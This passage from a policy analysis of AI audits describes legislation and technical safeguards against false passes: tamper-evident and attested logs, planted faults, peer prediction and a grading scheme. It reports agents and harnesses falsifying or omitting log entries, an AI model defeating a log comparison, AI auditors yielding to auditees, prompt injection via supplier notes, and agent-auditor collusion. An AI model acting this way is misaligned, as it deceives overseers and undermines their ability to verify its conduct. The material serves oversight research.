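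The overall opinion is also of limited use. Auditors judge each obligation separately, and a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 2% chance of failing each one would receive a negative opinion 64% of the time, the same opinion as a platform that failed half of them. The strict rule does prevent an auditor from giving a positive opinion to a platform with one serious breach and 49 successes, but readers have to study the individual findings.

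The Commission's case against the social network X suggests that a regulator should not wait for auditors. The Commission opened the case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports became public. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The audits may still have led platforms to fix less prominent problems, since a platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations within a month and publish its response. But the Commission's own ability to investigate gave platforms a reason to take the system seriously. Illinois has no comparable technical regulator for frontier AI.

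### Voluntary standards and federal bills

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator may test a model for a few dangerous abilities, while an auditor may spend months examining how the company makes decisions. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent reviews of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

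Desai's criticism of the accord is correct, even though her firm, Schellman, would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. But such a requirement would need careful design, because a rule written around established audit firms could exclude specialists such as METR, which know more about frontier models but have less experience of formal accreditation. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

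AEF-1, a standard from a group of independent evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, could fill part of the gap by setting minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. If evaluators all insist on the same conditions, a developer can't replace one that asks for more time with one that asks for less. But the standard has no legal force, and an evaluator that refuses to work on worse terms may end up with no access. SecureBio, for example, went ahead with its test of Astra despite the short deadline. The companies that signed the accord could make the standard much more effective by promising to meet it.

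Congress has not passed a law on AI audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the verification organisations that large frontier developers hire. A compulsory licence would be a stronger safeguard than California's optional designation, because a verifier that lost it could no longer do the required audits. Developers would still choose their verifiers, so the licensing body would have to watch for lenient ones. MLex (2026) also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was among the sponsors of bipartisan legislation introduced in July.

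Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that California's laws were a first step and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has already told officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work there.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five legislators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. The companies may have concluded that they could easily accept an audit they control in so many ways. They may also prefer a rule that makes their competitors keep a promise that only the two of them now keep. Under its own rules, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal system in place of its own only if that system also requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could still override the state by passing a law that expressly does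 so.

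## Technical safeguards against false passes

Laws on AI audits contain little about how a verifier can check that its evidence is genuine, or how a relying party can check that the verifier examined it. Some technical methods help with these problems, though most are prototypes or come from other fields.

### Evidence that the auditee cannot quietly alter

Most evidence about an AI agent comes from the company that runs it. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank such evidence in four levels by who could falsify it without being caught.

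The agent's own account of what it did is the weakest evidence, because the agent can leave out something it did, such as deleting a file. Provider logs are stronger evidence, because the company's systems record them and the agent can't edit them. A verifier can use these logs to detect a false account by the agent, but an employee with access to the servers could still rewrite them.

The third step adds signatures and outside witnesses. Software computes a fingerprint of each log entry, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The company could recompute the whole chain after an edit, so it regularly sends the latest fingerprint to outsiders, who keep a copy. The company could also show different versions of its log to different verifiers. *NovaFabric*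 (2026) describes a system that records what AI agents do and guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each fingerprint before anyone accepts it.

Witnesses can't stop a company from writing a false entry and then having it signed. The top step deals with this by producing the record inside attested hardware, a protected area of a chip that the computer's owner can't interfere with. The chip signs a statement identifying the exact program it is running, which a verifier can compare with the published version.

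| Tampering | Agent's own account | Provider logs | Signed and witnessed records | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falsifies its account | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The company or its AI provider rewrites the log later | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The provider invents a record before signing it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Someone breaks the chip's protection | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

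Attested hardware can also run the verifier's tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer loads an encrypted model and the verifier loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees what the other loaded. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the test and the result. A customer can later check that answers come from the tested model, which would expose a developer that released a different one.

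The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. They also had to compress the model, which probably explains part of its lower score on a test of general knowledge (51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model). If a developer released the full model, the attested result would apply to a slightly different one.

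Everyone involved must also trust the chip's maker, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. Running the same test on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a single compromised chip could then leak the model or the questions. Attestation also doesn't show whether the test was any good.

### Unaltered evidence and complete evidence

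A log can be free of tampering and still omit an important action. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signature and chain of fingerprints are valid, but the firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four.

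The fourth email doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, because a person may have used the same account. But the log's valid signature doesn't rule out a violation either. It confirms that the entries are the ones the agent's software wrote, but not that the software recorded every email the agent sent.

Yue Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that the agent's log alone isn't enough. The log could be identical in two months, even though every email had approval in the first and the agent sent an unlogged email without approval in the second. A verifier with only the log must reach the same verdict for both months, so if it confirms the firm's claim that every email had approval, it may be wrong. It needs a record that the agent and its operators don't write and that would reveal any email missing from the log.

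Refuting the claim is easier, because one email can be enough. In another of the example's emails, a user had clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, the claim is false. An agent's record of its own approvals is therefore weak evidence of human oversight, and even a genuine approval doesn't show that the person understood what they approved.

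In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on harnesses, the software that passes messages between an AI model and its tools and usually writes the log. They made one harness falsify its own records in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half, and its chain of fingerprints was still valid every time.

They then kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model and every program the harness started. A simple script compared the two records. Anything missing from the harness's log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in that log was an invention or a change. The comparison exposed all 28 falsifications. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs.

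Careful reading was a poor substitute. Given only the harness's log, the best of three AI readers at telling altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. A majority vote of human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. The AI readers also greatly overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

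Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request at a time. If the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the message and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This and one similar problem affected 19 of 28 runs, and the saved logs contained no sign of either.

The second record has weaknesses too. When the researchers asked an AI model to defeat the comparison, it succeeded in all 35 attempts by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log. A small change to the script then stopped all 50 further attempts. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each. The method also assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. Dai and colleagues could confirm theirs against the AI provider's own copies of 708 calls to the model. A frontier developer that runs its own model in its own harness would control all three records,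 so an outsider would have to keep one of them.

Verifiers' own records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that took fingerprints of public web pages to detect later changes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each page, and 74 of these had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. A fingerprint of part of a page is still valid, so signing or attestation would not reveal that the rest is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it excluded. METR's investigators at OpenAI instead tested for missing records using a random sample of messages.

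### Planting faults to test the verifier

Complete and genuine evidence is useless if nobody examines it. Planting known faults among the items a verifier has to check can reveal whether it examines them all. If it examines only a random half of the items, it has a 50% chance of coming across each fault, so its chance of catching all of five planted faults is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Requiring a perfect score would also fail many good verifiers. The diligent verifier in the example with 100 systems examines everything but finds only 80% of faults, so it has a 33% chance of catching all five planted faults. Planting more faults and lowering the pass mark makes the test fairer. With 20 planted faults and a pass mark of 13, the diligent verifier passes 97% of the time. An equally skilled verifier that examines only half of the items passes about 2% of the time.

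Planted faults also help to estimate how many real faults remain. If a verifier finds 8 real faults and 16 of 20 planted ones, its catch rate is about 80%, so it probably missed about 2 of around 10 real faults.

For both uses, the planted faults must be indistinguishable from real ones, and the verifier must not know which faults were planted. A verifier that can recognise the planted faults will report only those. If they are easier to find than real faults, the test will overstate the verifier's catch rate.

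The second condition is easy to break. In *CrossAudit*, Dong and Chen (2026) planted 43 faults in research work to test a system in which one company's AI model audits another company's model. A later audit of the project's files found that the trial had not been properly blind, and they had to correct their results. In an AI evaluation, the developer often has to help insert a fault into its model, and a developer that wants a lenient report could tell the verifier where to look. An administrator could avoid this by planting faults in the transcripts or files that the verifier reviews instead.

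The test also needs items without faults, because a verifier that rejects everything will catch every planted fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a trial with 65 planted faults and 69 sound changes to scientific software. The system's checks stopped 64 of the faults. A verifier shouldn't get credit for rejecting a faulty item because of something harmless. In this trial, a language model read the reasons for the 46 rejections by one of the system's AI agents and judged that 44 were for the planted fault.

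This result is encouraging, but the system's developers also designed the faults. Small trials are even less informative. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), AI auditors found 10 of 12 planted faults and accepted all 12 sound items. With so few faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. Both misses were technical errors that produced no report, so they are weak evidence of the auditors' skill.

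### Blind duplicates

An administrator can also send the same item to two verifiers without telling either of them. This blind duplicate gives neither verifier a result to copy, whereas a back-check usually follows the first verifier's report. The test relies on faults already in the item, so nobody has to invent realistic ones.

The overall rate of agreement between two verifiers is a poor measure of their diligence. Suppose again that 20 of 100 systems are faulty. Two diligent verifiers who each independently find 80% of the faulty systems will disagree on an average of 6.4 systems, and so will two lazy verifiers who each independently find 20%. Both pairs agree on almost 94% of the systems, because most systems are sound.

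The administrator should instead measure what share of one verifier's faults the other verifier also found. This share is 80% for the diligent pair and 20% for the lazy pair. Shared blind spots can make it misleadingly high, because two verifiers who find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones will look more thorough than they are.

Sending an item to the same AI judge twice tests only its consistency. Dong and Chen cite a study of 21 AI judges in which two judges in commercial use gave very consistent verdicts but were strongly biased by the order of the answers.

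### Recording the first verdict

*Who Audits the Auditors?* found in an experiment that AI auditors sometimes drop a correct objection after the auditee replies, even if the reply contains no new evidence. A verifier can guard against this by recording its verdict and reasons before the auditee sees them. It could also send a digital fingerprint of that record to an outside witness, which would prove when it wrote the verdict without revealing the verdict itself.

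The auditee can then reply, and the verifier can still change its verdict. The relying party or the verifier's supervisor can compare the verdicts from before and after the reply and check whether new evidence justified the change. If a verifier dropped 30 objections in a year but received new evidence for only 5 of them, its supervisor should ask about the other 25. The supervisor could also give a second verifier the evidence from both sides without the auditee's arguments.

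Recording a verifier's first verdict does not protect against a verifier that was lenient from the start. Once verifiers know that someone will count how often they change their verdicts, some may make the first one vaguer so that they never have to change it. Requiring a clear pass or fail on each point would make it harder to be vague.

### Checks with fixed rules

Persuasion has no effect on a simple program that applies fixed rules. In the system that Dong and Chen designed, scripts check each piece of research for problems such as inconsistent units and missing data sources before any AI model reads it. If a script finds a serious fault, no model may overrule the script. Dong and Chen include the scripts because AI models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and so may share mistakes. If the AI author and the AI auditor still disagree after three rounds of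 changes, a person decides.

Fixed rules work best on questions with an exact answer. A script can confirm that the figures in a report match the test results, or that the model a developer released has the same fingerprint as the one the verifier tested. A script can't determine whether a model's false answer was an honest mistake.

A script also checks only what someone thought to write down. All 12 faulty items in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* had passed an automated proof check, in some cases because the property it proved was too weak. A script may also have the same problems as the system it checks. If both read the same incomplete file, the script will confirm a wrong result.

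### Paying verifiers to predict one another

In peer prediction, a verifier's pay depends on how well its report predicts another verifier's report on the same system. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for cases where nobody can check reports against the truth.

Paying verifiers whenever they agree would fail, because two verifiers that passed everything would always agree. Later payment schemes use several items and reward only the agreement that comes from examining the same one. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes such payments as rewards for the information one report carries about another. A simple score is the rate at which verifiers agree when they examine the same system, minus the rate at which they agree when each examines a different one.

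Suppose 20% of systems are faulty, and diligent verifiers find 80% of faults and never fail a sound system. The table shows what different strategies would score.

| What the two verifiers do | Agreement on the same system | Agreement on different systems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and report honestly | 93.6% | 73.1% | 20.5 points |
| One looks and the other passes everything | 84% | 84% | 0 |
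| Both pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both fail every system whose name begins with A to M (half of them) | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

If a perfect 100 points were worth $1 million, two honest verifiers would each earn about $205,000 per system on average, while a verifier that passed everything would earn nothing. The $205,000 just covers the $200,000 cost of looking in the earlier example.

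But two colluding verifiers who chose which systems to fail by the first letter of each system's name would earn $500,000 each without examining anything. The method rewards them because their reports predict each other perfectly, and it cannot detect that the reports are unrelated to the faults. Two verifiers could get a similar result without colluding if both handed the work to the same AI model and copied its mistakes.

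Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that this problem extends beyond this score to a large class of such methods, in which the payer doesn't know in advance how common each finding is. Under these methods, honesty can never pay more than certain schemes in which everyone agrees to swap labels, for example by reporting every fault as a pass and every pass as a fault.

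Peer prediction also becomes expensive when faults are rare. If only 1% of systems are faulty, two diligent verifiers score 1.3 points, and a perfect score would have to be worth almost $16 million to cover the cost of looking. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) therefore combines peer prediction with planted items, so that there is always something to find. In this design, which is for blockchains, a verifier can't expect to profit without looking, as long as the other verifiers are honest. The design also limits the harm a few colluding verifiers can do.

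People may not respond to peer-prediction payments as the theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), participants told the truth more often when paid a fixed amount than when paid by peer prediction. However, the task took almost no effort, so participants had little reason to be lazy, and nobody had told them that honesty was a good strategy.

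Peer prediction is therefore a poor fit for the few dozen organisations that evaluate frontier AI, many of which know one another. It might work better for a large pool of anonymous reviewers who each read a few transcripts and can't easily contact the others.

### Statistical signs of false passes

Researchers can sometimes detect false passes from the reports alone. In Gujarat, suspiciously many pollution readings fell just under the legal limit. Suppose an AI standard requires models to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests, and a regulator receives 200 reports. Eight give a refusal rate between 89% and 90%, and 60 give a rate between 90% and 91%. If results this close to 90% were equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a billion.

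The cluster may have a cause other than fraud. Developers may have improved their models until they passed and then stopped, which is how a standard is supposed to work. They may also have repeated a test until they passed by chance. On a 200-question test, a model that refuses 89% of dangerous requests has a better than one in three chance of scoring at least 90%. If its developer can try three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 75%.

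To find out why models passed, a regulator can retest some of them. Most should pass again if the developers had improved them, but many would fail if the developers had picked lucky results or their verifiers had invented the figures.

Repeated text is another sign, as in the leaked Delve reports, and it is most suspicious in test results. Figures can also be too regular. If a verifier reports exactly the same score for five runs of a test, it may have run the test once or not at all, unless the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

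Even an accurate warning sign can flag more honest reports than false ones when false reports are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a statistical test flags 90% of the false reports and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 false reports and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged reports will be honest. The test is still useful for deciding which reports to re-check first, but a regulator shouldn't punish anyone because of a flag alone.

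Harmless details that nobody foresaw often cause false alarms. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the comparison script at first flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of these contained a final output that the harness didn't need to send back to the model, so the second record of messages didn't include it. After the researchers allowed for such cases, the script flagged one log. Because they had already read these logs, they tested the method again on new logs with the rules fixed in advance.

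Statistical signs also become less useful as verifiers learn about them, because a verifier that invents results can spread them out and vary its wording. Planted faults are harder to evade, because a verifier that can't recognise them as planted has to do the checks to find them.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander combine several of these ideas in a scheme for grading how independent an audit of an AI agent is. The scheme grades the audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the verifier, which technical components the verifier shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

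| Grade | Control of the verifier | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators check their own work | Same model family and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Provider logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, company and tools | Signed and witnessed records |
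| 3 | A verifier that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No shared AI components, or checks with fixed rules | Records from attested hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades because a single weakness can be enough for a false pass. A captured verifier can sign a false report whatever the evidence shows, and an honest one can still miss faults that its model shares with the agent. A verifier appointed by a regulator still gets an overall grade of 0 if it uses the agent's model and relies on the agent's own account. If a company won't reveal which components it uses, the grade for shared components is at most 1.

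#### What the scheme's model predicts

Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the scheme to a hypothetical AI agent that compares a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries. They considered four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator rewriting the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor.

Like DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, their calculation multiplies the chance of finding a fault (here, one the agent missed) by the chance of reporting it. If the evidence is too weak to reveal that type of fault, the result is zero.

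In an ordinary internal audit, a second AI agent from the same model family checks the provider's logs and a human team reports what it finds. Under the model's assumptions, the second agent shares 90% of its misses with the first, and so finds only 9.9% of the faults that the first missed, and the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. The audit therefore reports 5.9% of the faults that its evidence can reveal. It reports none of the other two types, because provider logs can't reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination.

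An external firm that uses different AI models, attested records and fixed-rule checks does far better than the internal audit. Under the model's assumptions, the firm finds at least 85.9% of each type of fault and reports 90% of what it finds, so it reports 77.3% of the type of fault it is least likely to catch. The equivalent figure for the internal audit is zero, because someone who wanted a false pass could choose a fault that the logs don't reveal.

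| Arrangement | Three grades | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
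| Regulator's verifier, different models, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, an internal team with different AI models and better records surfaces many more faults than an external firm that uses the agent's own model family, but this depends heavily on the internal team's honesty. If the team reported only a quarter of what it found, like the captured verifier in the example with 100 systems, it would surface about 21% of faults in the worst case.

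#### How far to trust the figures

All of these percentages follow from assumed values rather than measurements of real audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as expected detection rates. When they varied the share of misses in common from 80% to 95% and the internal team's reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The external audit's 77.3% is just as uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that combining different models with fixed rules leaves only 5% of misses in common. Fixed rules may not help against hidden instructions or secret coordination. If the share of common misses for those faults is 46%, as the study of nine AI judges suggests, the worst case falls to 45.8%. That is still better than the internal audit's worst case, which remains zero as long as provider logs can't reveal two of the four faults.

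The model also leaves out false alarms, so a verifier that rejected everything would look ideal. It doesn't count faults the human team might find itself, which makes the internal audit look worse than many real ones would be.

The lowest grade is easy to understand, but it leaves out useful information. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 64 combinations of grades and found that overall grade 1 covers audits with worst cases from 0% to 51.6%. For high-risk systems, they suggest a minimum of 2 on all three grades, which would give a worst case of 45.8%. An internal team with different models and attested records would fail this requirement, even though its modelled worst case is 51.6%. An average would be more misleading, because a high grade for control of the verifier could offset worthless evidence. They therefore want verifiers to publish all three grades, so a relying party can see which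 part of the audit is weak.
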